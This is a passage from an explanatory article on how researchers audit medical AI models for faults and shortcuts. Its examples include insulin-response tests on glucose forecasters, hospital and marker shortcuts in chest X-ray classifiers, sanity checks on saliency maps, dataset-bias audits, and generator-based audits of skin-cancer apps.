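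*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as what the model would do if an input changed slightly. Suppose a model forecasts 150 with no insulin, 170 with five units and 160 with six. The five-unit dose scores +20 relative to no insulin, but a sixth unit would lower the forecast. The paper points out that once an examiner has a definite question, running the model repeatedly can work better.

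### Changing the insulin and nothing else

Kushner and colleagues did something similar in 2020, three years before the SHAP study by Prendin and colleagues. They trained three small networks to forecast glucose an hour ahead from half an hour of glucose and insulin records. Two were ordinary, and in the third they restricted the signs of the weights so that more insulin could never raise the forecast.

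For each network, software then searched for the largest rise in the forecast that up to 0.1 units of extra insulin could cause. The search used the network's weights, but anyone able to query the model could check the results by comparing its forecasts with and without the extra insulin. Both ordinary networks failed, sometimes forecasting higher glucose when given more insulin. Some of these failures involved glucose patterns that patients seldom have, so the researchers repeated the search on 10,800 glucose sequences from a clinical trial. The results were nearly the same.

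In one real sequence, glucose had fallen to a dangerously low 43 mg/dL. Increasing the insulin dose given 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL. The restricted network passed the test, and its typical error was 46 mg/dL, about the same as the ordinary networks' 46 and 47.

Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, ran a similar test on newer designs, using records from 25 people with automated pumps. When glucose was at least 180, they added a corrective dose of up to two units to the input and checked whether the forecast fell or stayed the same. They also updated the input for active insulin to keep the altered record consistent.

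| Network | Average error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | Expected response to the largest extra dose |
|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 17.5 | 1% |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 15.8 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.0 | 41% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 16.2 | 71% |
| The same, trained to agree with glucose equations | 16.2 | 85% |

The errors are medians for periods with basal insulin records, and the percentages are medians across people, recording periods and forecast lengths. The GRU had the lowest error but responded correctly only 11% of the time. All the networks almost always responded correctly to extra carbohydrate when glucose was low, perhaps because people treat lows with sugar alone, so those records show the effect of carbohydrate without insulin. Zhang and colleagues trained each network only once per person and recording period, so retraining could change the exact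 ranking. The test was also lenient, because a network that ignored the dose would have passed.

So varying the insulin input would very probably have exposed the fault in Prendin's plain network too. A Shapley value is an average of such changes. In the worked example, adding insulin raised the forecast by 5 without carbohydrate and by 15 with it, and an examiner would have noticed the fault from either change. The average can also hide the fact that a fault appears only at meals. If insulin lowered the forecast by 5 without food and raised it by 25 with food, the score would still be +10, and an examiner would have to look at the two changes separately to see the pattern.

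Attribution scores every input at once, which is an advantage when the examiner does not know which one to suspect. Here, knowledge of physiology had already given reason to check insulin. The two methods can also be used together. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) describes a forecaster whose developers used attribution to identify recent insulin and exercise as the reasons for forecasts of low glucose, and separately varied the insulin dose, its timing, the carbohydrate and the exercise. Other experiments have planted faults to test whether people who read attributions notice them.

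### The right direction is not enough

Namazi and Shakeri tested whether glucose forecasting models could support insulin dosing. They trained the models on simulated patients, then compared their forecasts under altered insulin plans with the simulator's results. When the basal supply changed, five neural networks and one conventional statistical model correctly predicted the direction of the effect four hours later in only 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The statistical model did worst, so a simpler design did not prevent the error.

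For boluses, the same six models got the direction right in 48% to 86% of cases. Namazi and Shakeri think basal insulin may be harder because its misleading association with high glucose was larger relative to its true effect. A seventh model could not respond to insulin because its design kept insulin records out of the glucose forecast.

Developers can train a model to predict the effects of insulin and carbohydrate in the right direction. *Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) adds a penalty during training whenever a small increase in insulin raises the forecast or a small increase in carbohydrate lowers it. The penalty also applies if the response is implausibly large or close to zero, so ignoring the input is penalized too. In tests on simulated patients, the model's forecasts fell with more insulin and rose with more carbohydrate.

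Another approach combines a neural network with known physiology in a digital twin, a model fitted to one person. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) compared 394 twins with the people they represented. On average, the twins spent 75.1% of the time in the target glucose range, and the people spent 74.4%. A close match on such averages alone does not show that a twin would respond correctly to a dose the person never took.

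A model can correctly predict the direction of a bolus's effect and still be a poor guide to dosing, because choosing a dose also requires getting the size of the effect right. In Namazi and Shakeri's test, the statistical model got the direction right in 86% of cases, more often than any of the networks. But when they used its forecasts to pick from 14 bolus options, they got the one that was best in the simulator in only 6% of episodes, compared with 31% for the most successful network. Always choosing one fixed option would have matched the best choice in 47.5% of episodes, although the researchers could identify that option only with hindsight.

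## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

In the glucose studies, examiners had a physiological reason to suspect one input, insulin. They have no similar starting point with an X-ray, because a neural network trained to find a disease can use any pattern in the image's tens of thousands of pixels that correlates with the label. Studies from 2018 and 2020 found that models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 relied partly on shortcuts, namely signs of where an X-ray came from.

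### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept X-rays from a group of Indiana hospitals for external validation. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, most of which showed patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The rate was 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

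| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either alone because their pneumonia rates differed. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

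So the Indiana result was no worse than the results within each training hospital. The misleading figure was 0.931, which a developer could have published as the model's accuracy.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do only that, and it identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A map of the regions it relied on highlighted a metal token that staff place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. A third network, trained to recognise departments within Mount Sinai, correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only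 when they looked through the images afterwards.

The second network showed that the hospital can be identified from the images, but not that the pneumonia model used this information. To test this, the researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its 3,807 images showed pneumonia, but the rise on the training hospitals is hard to explain unless the model used the hospital as a shortcut.

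### COVID-19 models tested on X-rays from elsewhere

Early in the pandemic, several groups announced models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks using the same method. The researchers were based at the University of Washington's Allen School, and their work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 (Allen School, 2021). Their first dataset had 408 COVID-positive X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second had positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain.

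Networks trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the second, Spanish dataset. This presumably means that the AUC's margin above 0.5 halved, since halving the AUC itself would leave a model no better than chance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, although the sources of the Spanish images were more similar to one another.

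A fall in accuracy alone does not prove that a model uses shortcuts. The networks might have been too complex, or the images from scientific papers might have shown more obvious disease. DeGrave and colleagues tested the first explanation by trying simpler models, and the second by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained both times. They then used saliency maps to investigate what the networks were using.

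### How a gradient becomes a saliency map

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Suppose an image has only two pixels, one on the metal token with brightness a = 0.8 and one on the lung with brightness b = 0.5. The network has two internal units:

unit 1 = max(0, 2a − b)

unit 2 = max(0, b − a)

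disease score = 3 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2

The computer makes the map in four steps:

1. It runs the image through the network. Unit 1 is 1.1. Unit 2 is 0, because b − a is negative. The score is 3.3.
2. It works backwards from the score to the units. Each increase of 1 in unit 1 adds 3 to the score. Unit 2 is switched off, and a tiny change in either pixel would leave it off, so it contributes nothing.
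3. It continues back to the pixels, multiplying the numbers along each path. The gradient is 3 × 2 = 6 for the token and 3 × (−1) = −3 for the lung.
4. It colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, often ignoring the sign. The token comes out twice as bright as the lung.

Steps 2 and 3 use the network's weights and the state of its units, so this method needs white-box access. An examiner with only the outputs could approximate the result by changing one pixel at a time. For example, raising a by 0.01, to 0.81, raises the score by 0.06, to 3.36, and 0.06 ÷ 0.01 is 6. But the networks of Zech and colleagues took images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a single map would require 50,176 extra queries, and the model would have to return a precise score each time.

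Researchers can make a map from outputs alone with less computation by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the score changes. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) calls such methods removal-based. They measure something slightly different, because an X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data.

Gradients can also miss important features. Suppose a model's score is 2a until a reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1 however bright the token gets. At a = 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without the token. A method called Integrated Gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along the way from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image:

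pixel's score = (brightness − baseline brightness) × average gradient

Here the gradient is 2 for the first five-eighths of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1.25. The token's score is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is the whole rise. DeGrave and colleagues used a version called Expected Gradients, which averages the results over many baselines, in their case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data.

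### Markers, corners and shoulders

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, which differed in style between the sources, and arrows that appeared only in images from the online collection. On one positive X-ray the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and on another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm, the muscle under the lungs. Radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19. These regions probably reflected differences in how staff positioned the patients.

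To test whether the model relied on the markers highlighted in the maps, the researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the odds for the negative image by more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the odds for the positive image by more.

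In another negative X-ray, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the model's predicted odds of disease about 700-fold. These are single examples with extreme scores, so the exact factors matter little, but they confirm that the model responded to details unrelated to the disease. The researchers also trained an image-generating network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and it changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs.

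DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They also warned that external validation can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could score well by detecting men. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that learned to detect the tube might pass tests at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

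### Maps that barely changed with random weights

The altered images confirmed the features that the COVID-19 maps had pointed to, but some kinds of saliency map would have been poor guides. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network's behaviour should change completely.

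| Method | How it works | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | As in the four steps above | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients at a late layer, which gives a coarser map | Map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero on the way back | Map barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous two maps | Map barely changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients from a baseline | Map looked similar, but its signs were scrambled |

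For a photograph of a bird, several methods still produced maps showing a recognisable bird after the researchers had randomised much of the network. The maps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, which is standard software that outlines objects without a trained model. A doctor could find such a map convincing because it outlines the right organ, even if the model is useless.

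Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, any black part of the image scores zero whatever the model's weights are, so the object's outline remains visible even after the weights are randomised. But as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, the ranking of pixels by signed score lost almost all relation to the original. People who look only at the map's brightness would not notice this change.

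A second check produced similar results. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers, and compared their saliency maps with those of properly trained networks. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image for the networks trained on shuffled labels.

Two replies narrowed the conclusion. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task and the images. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. On this evidence, the check gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*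 (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised, which agrees with the original finding about signs.

The check is still useful as a minimum requirement. Passing it shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that the map is correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that nobody knows what the correct map is for an ordinary image.

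### Why the location is not enough

Even an accurate map shows only where the influential pixels are. For example, a model might score an X-ray by the total brightness of the lungs. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look whiter, but so can the exposure setting. Every lung pixel has the same gradient in both cases, so the plain gradient map is identical whether disease or the exposure setting raised the score.

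In the study by Zech and colleagues, the network could identify the hospital without the metal token. The researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia model could therefore recognise the hospital from the lungs themselves, and its saliency map would highlight the lungs, as a radiologist would hope.

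A map that highlights a corner or a marker thus reveals a likely fault, while one that highlights the lungs doesn't settle whether the model is faulty. DeGrave's dissertation also criticises how few maps developers examine. Groups that built COVID-19 models typically published one to three, too few to expose a fault that appears on only some images.

### Fingerprints of a single machine

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* that buying identical equipment may not be enough for hospitals to avoid the problem. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. They examined four machines of the same model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy or faulty sensors.

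The next test used images of people taken on two of the machines. Software corrected the known faults and most of the visible differences disappeared, but a network could still tell the machines apart perfectly. It did almost as well with patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, when it had data from several wavelengths of light (an AUC of 0.98). With one wavelength, the AUC was 0.74.

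Next, the researchers trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. They varied how strongly the disease correlated with one machine in the training data. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, 75% of one machine's images might show patients with the disease, compared with 25% of the other's. A network trained on such data did well only if the test data had a similar or stronger imbalance. On other data, it tended to classify people scanned on the first machine as ill and those scanned on the second as healthy. When the disease and the machine were perfectly correlated in training, the network's prediction depended on the machine alone.

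The saliency maps, made with a variant of Grad-CAM, centred on the tissue when there was no imbalance. As the imbalance grew, they shifted towards the area above the skin and the edges of the image, where the machine's noise is easiest to see. Networks trained on balanced data worked about equally well on both machines, even though the fingerprints were still there. Hospitals planning a joint study can therefore prevent much of the harm by scanning both patients and healthy volunteers on every machine.

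### Removing a shortcut from a trained model

Developers can try to correct a model that has already learned a shortcut. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends Reveal2Revise, a four-step procedure for doing this: find the shortcut, locate it inside the model, train the model to stop using it, and test the model again.

To find candidates, software picks out images for which the model's explanations or internal activity are unusual, and experts decide whether these have a medical reason. The second step uses the numbers that one of the network's layers produces for each image. By comparing images with and without, say, a sticking plaster, the software finds a direction in those numbers that represents the plaster:

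shortcut score = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the layer's list of numbers for image x, h is the direction, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. A high score suggests the image contains a plaster. People check the highest-scoring images and correct the labels, and the software recalculates the direction. Attribution can then trace the direction back to particular pixels. This saves experts from searching thousands of images by hand.

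Pahde and colleagues tested the procedure on skin images, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings, using both real shortcuts and ones they had added. They report that it made three types of network more robust. But the procedure requires access to the network's weights, and some shortcuts are hard to separate from the disease. For example, a network may represent the colours of a skin cancer and the patient's natural skin tone in overlapping ways, so removing one could damage the other.

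### Looking for shortcuts before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed G-AUDIT, a tool that examines data before anyone trains a model on them. ICT&health (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026) and other outlets reported the study's publication in the summer of 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), describes the method, which builds on the image-only *Data AUDIT* (2023).

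Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers behind G-AUDIT, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. A cancer clinic often photographs moles beside a ruler, while a general skin clinic does not. A model trained on images from both may learn to associate rulers with cancer. This can happen only if the ruler helps predict the label and the model can detect it in the image. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately.

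The first is utility, the amount by which knowing an attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the images show cancer, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose half the images contain a ruler, and cancer appears in 75% of those and 25% of the rest. Knowing whether an image contains a ruler reduces the uncertainty to 0.81 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.19. If cancer were equally common with and without a ruler, the utility would be zero. The tool also corrects the result for chance.

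The second property is detectability. To measure it, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image, then check its predictions against the records for images left out of training. For skin images they train separate networks on cancerous and harmless cases, because otherwise a network could guess that a ruler was present by recognising the cancer.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information:

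| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the image file rather than the patient, and they probably stand in for the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized all the images to the same size before the test, so the network must have inferred the original height and width from other traces.

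To estimate how much harm a utility as small as 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial, always visible mark to the images, gave it a similar utility in training, and reversed its link with cancer in testing. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the pattern would rarely reverse so completely in a real clinic.

The zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not help to predict cancer in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would not have made a model more accurate. A model could still make more errors on dark skin if it was trained on few examples of it, and G-AUDIT does not measure that.

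An attribute can also score high for good reasons. In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, ventilator use was highly detectable, and ventilated patients are more seriously ill. Drenkow and colleagues accept that a medical expert must decide which attributes are legitimate. In doctors' notes, the tool ranked clinical specialty above race and sex as a likely shortcut to two of three kinds of stigmatising language. But about 95% of patients in the children's department were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat racial groups differently.

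The audit covers only attributes that somebody recorded. If no one noted which X-rays had a metal token, the tool could find the token only indirectly, through the name of the hospital. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to test for some unrecorded properties. It trains each of several networks to respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether that network can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays. The networks could do so on COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only the tested properties as shortcuts in those three collections. Both kinds of audit also require the dataset, which an outside examiner of a commercial model seldom has.

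## Phone apps for skin cancer examined with altered images

Some phone apps estimate from a photograph whether a mark on the skin could be cancer. The main worry is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Doctors can usually cure it if they find it early, but it can look like a harmless mole. An app that misses a melanoma may lead its user not to see a doctor, and one that gives too many false alarms sends healthy people to clinics.

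Saliency maps are little help in finding out what such an app's model has learned. On a chest X-ray, a map can expose a shortcut by highlighting a metal token in the corner, but a mole's colour, texture and pattern all lie in the same part of the picture, so a map can't show which of them the model uses. Alex DeGrave, who had led the COVID-19 X-ray study, worked with Cai and colleagues on *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). They made three kinds of saliency map for one skin classifier and learned only that it might rely on the mole itself. They also had software produce two realistic versions of each photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant, and asked dermatologists what differed. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of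 medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

### Five models and three sets of images

The audit covered five classifiers, including two from phone apps that anyone could download. Some were built for ordinary photographs and others for dermoscopic images, which doctors take with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

| Model | Origin | Intended images |
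|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model from 2017 | Both kinds |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version gained approval in Europe | Ordinary |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Ordinary |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Ordinary |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

The researchers used only images of melanomas and of harmless marks that resemble them. They took 20,260 dermoscopic images, mostly of light skin, from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a more varied collection from online atlases. Some of the models had trained on these images, which would make those models look more accurate than they are.

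To measure accuracy more fairly, the researchers added 282 photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set from Stanford's clinics that became public only after they had obtained the models. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. None of the five models reached satisfactory accuracy on DDI. The set includes many people with dark skin, but the result does not show that skin tone was the cause, because the set also includes rare conditions and doctors tend to biopsy marks that are hard to judge.

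### Training a generator against each classifier

A generator, which is a neural network, produced the altered images by taking a photograph and a target score and returning a changed photograph. The classifier's scores run from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), and the researchers divided this range into ten equal bands to use as targets. The generator produces the benign version of a mole when the target is low and the malignant version when it is high.

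Training adjusts the generator to reduce a total penalty:

penalty = unrealistic look + 3 × lost detail + missed target

The penalty for an unrealistic look comes from another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The missed target is the gap between the target and the classifier's actual score for the new image. For a photograph x, the lost detail is:

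lost detail = |x − G(x, own score)| + |x − G(G(x, target), own score)|

G(x, target) is the generator's version of x for that target, and the bars mean the sum of the differences between pixels. The generator should return a photograph unchanged if the target matches the photograph's current score, and should be able to undo its own changes. If it replaced one mole with a different one, it could not restore the original and would receive a large penalty.

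Suppose a mole scores 0.3 and the target is 0.95. If the generator returns the photograph unchanged, the image looks real and loses no detail, but its score misses the target. If the generator adds a black blotch, the score might rise far enough, but the discriminator would easily detect the fake. If the classifier responds to dark pigment, darkening the mole slightly could keep all three penalties low.

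The method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, originally used a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues used their judgement to lower it to 3, where they could see clear differences between the two versions while the images still resembled the original.

The researchers also corrected a flaw in the original method that could have misled an examiner. The discriminator had compared each altered image with real images that had the target score, so if photographs of melanomas often contained a ruler, the generator might add one even though the classifier ignored it. In the new version, the discriminator compared altered images with real images of every score. To test the correction, they trained a classifier on images without artificial marks, then added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original method altered the dot, although the classifier had no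 reason to use it, while the new version left it unchanged.

Each classifier needed two generators, one for dermoscopic images and one for ordinary photographs, for a total of ten. Training each generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics card.

### What the dermatologists recorded

The researchers kept a pair of images only if the classifier put the two versions on opposite sides of its threshold and neither of two dermatologists saw obvious flaws in them. To compare the five classifiers fairly, they used only images whose pairs met both criteria for every classifier. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

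Both dermatologists judged every pair. Software shuffled the pairs and the left-right order, so the dermatologists did not know which model was involved or which version it had scored as malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

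For every model and both kinds of image, the benign and malignant versions differed most often in how dark the lesion's pigment was. The malignant version was nearly always darker, as a dermatologist would expect. Several models also responded to other accepted signs of melanoma, such as more colours or an irregular pigment network.

Other differences have no established place in diagnosis. They included hair, brown spots and visible grooves on the surrounding skin, and a pink tint across the whole image. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* quotes DeGrave's explanation that pinkness could come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance. The models often responded to these features in different ways:

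| Model | Distinctive responses |
|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Scored pinker images as more benign |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Scored darker lesions as more benign on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on; scored skin with visible grooves as more benign |
| Scanoma | Scored pinker images as more malignant; scored skin with visible grooves as more benign |
| SSCD | Responded to white spots and visible pores in the lesion |
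| SIIM-ISIC | Responded most to a blue-white veil over the lesion, an accepted sign of melanoma; also responded to darker and cooler-coloured images |

The explanations for these responses are mostly guesses. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which could explain why hair was sometimes associated with the malignant version of ordinary photographs. In dermoscopic images, though, hair was usually associated with the benign version.

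Scanoma's outputs most often matched the dermatologists' judgements about which image looked more like melanoma, but other models detected melanoma more accurately. A model can respond to the features experts use and still weigh them badly.

### Darker skin and pinker light

In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was in the skin around the lesion, which was consistently darker in the malignant version. All five models were sensitive to this difference. It appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on images of light skin.

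This could mean that the models give more false alarms on dark skin. But in some images only the edge of the lesion or a shadow had darkened, and a generator can change several features at once, so the images don't show whether the models respond to skin tone or lighting. DeGrave and colleagues consider both explanations worrying. Camera makers have often tuned colours to suit light skin, so a model that responds to lighting or colour balance may still treat dark skin differently.

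The researchers could test colour separately because ordinary software can change it without altering anything else in an image. They tinted all 20,260 dermoscopic images and compared each model's scores before and after. The direction of the effect matched what the dermatologists had recorded. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A change of that size could move many moles across a threshold of 0.5, and a phone's automatic colour correction makes the same kind of adjustment. Anyone can repeat this test on an app that accepts uploaded photographs and shows its score.

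No such software existed for most of the other features. For example, nobody could reliably remove an irregular pigment network without changing the rest of the mole. For those features, the evidence depends on the generator and the dermatologists.

### What the audit needed and what it could miss

The generator learns from the gradient of the classifier's score, so the method requires white-box access, including the classifier's weights. Several developers refused to share their weights, including those of the latest ModelDerm, who planned to sell it. The phone apps were easier to examine because each stored its entire model in its Android installation file, and the researchers extracted the weights from that file. This would not work with an app that sends photographs to a company's server for analysis.

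The researchers also audited only the networks, not the apps as people use them. For example, SSCD asks the user to draw a box around the mole, but the researchers replaced this step with an automatic crop from the centre of the image. The audit would therefore not reveal any errors caused by a badly drawn box.

Examiners who don't have access to a model's weights can alter the skin itself. DeGrave describes investigators who compared a skin cancer system's outputs before and after they applied gentian violet, an ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. They found that the system, which was approved in Europe, relied partly on the ink. Examiners can only run this kind of test on a feature they already suspect, whereas an image generator can reveal one that nobody had thought of.

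Even then, someone has to recognise the feature. Two dermatologists will easily name hair or redness, but they may overlook a faint texture that only a neural network uses, or have no word for it. The count of pairs is also a poor measure of a feature's importance, because a small colour shift can change the score greatly and still go unnoticed. The generator produces images like those in its training data, so it will seldom show how a model responds to something rare.

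### Synthetic melanomas for every skin type

Image generators can also create test sets for groups with few real photographs. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on about 500,000 ISIC images with descriptions of the patient and the diagnosis. They then prompted it to produce 850 melanoma images for each of the 96 combinations of two sexes, eight age groups and the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from I (skin that burns most easily) to VI (the darkest skin). The full set contains 81,600 images.

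This generator uses no information about the classifier under test, so an examiner needs only the classifier's outputs. But the images are not altered copies of the same photograph, so a difference between two groups could come from differences in the melanomas as well as in the skin.

The researchers ran three public melanoma classifiers on the synthetic images and on real images from the MILK10k collection. The table shows the share of melanomas each classifier detected in the skin types where it performed best and worst.

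| Classifier | Synthetic, best | Synthetic, worst | Real, best | Real, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 6% (type III) | 3% (type IV) | 30% (type II) | 13% (type I) |
| MelaNet | 70% (type VI) | 57% (type IV) | 69% (type I) | 35% (type V) |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 52% (type VI) | 39% (type IV) | 46% (type III) | 31% (type I) |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that synthetic images can be used for fairness testing because they gave similar patterns to real images. The patterns did match for sex, with each classifier detecting more melanomas in the same sex on both sets. For skin type, the overall ranking of the three classifiers was the same, but no classifier had the same best or worst skin type on both sets. An examiner using only the synthetic images would have concluded that MelaNet works best on the darkest skin, but on the real images it did best on the lightest.

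The real images may be misleading because they may include few melanomas on type I skin. The three classifiers' exact detection rates for that type are all consistent with a group of only 16. With 11 of 16 detected, as for MelaNet, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 86%. The comparison is therefore too imprecise to tell whether the synthetic images correctly show the effect of skin type.

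Another problem is that the skin in the generated images does not look steadily darker from type I to type VI. Watanabe and colleagues reply that real photographs show the same thing, because lighting and camera settings vary so much. That may be so, but an examiner still cannot confirm that the generator has produced dark skin at all. And since every image shows a melanoma, an examiner cannot use the set to measure false alarms, which the DeGrave audit gave reason to expect on darker skin.

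Real photographs with confirmed diagnoses therefore remain the better test. Shah and Agarwal (2026) uploaded 102 DDI images, half of them showing malignant lesions, to three skin apps and ChatGPT for *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*. They did not need the companies' cooperation. However, DDI is now public, so developers of newer apps may have trained on it.

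### How well current apps work

On 1 December 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a test of ten popular apps on photographs of nearly 200 skin marks with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. No app could both detect cancer reliably and recognise harmless marks, according to the Russian news report *Ни одно из 10 приложений для проверки родинок не распознало рак кожи* (Хусаинов, 2026). One app missed all 20 melanomas. Even allowing for chance, its true melanoma detection rate is unlikely to be above about 14%.

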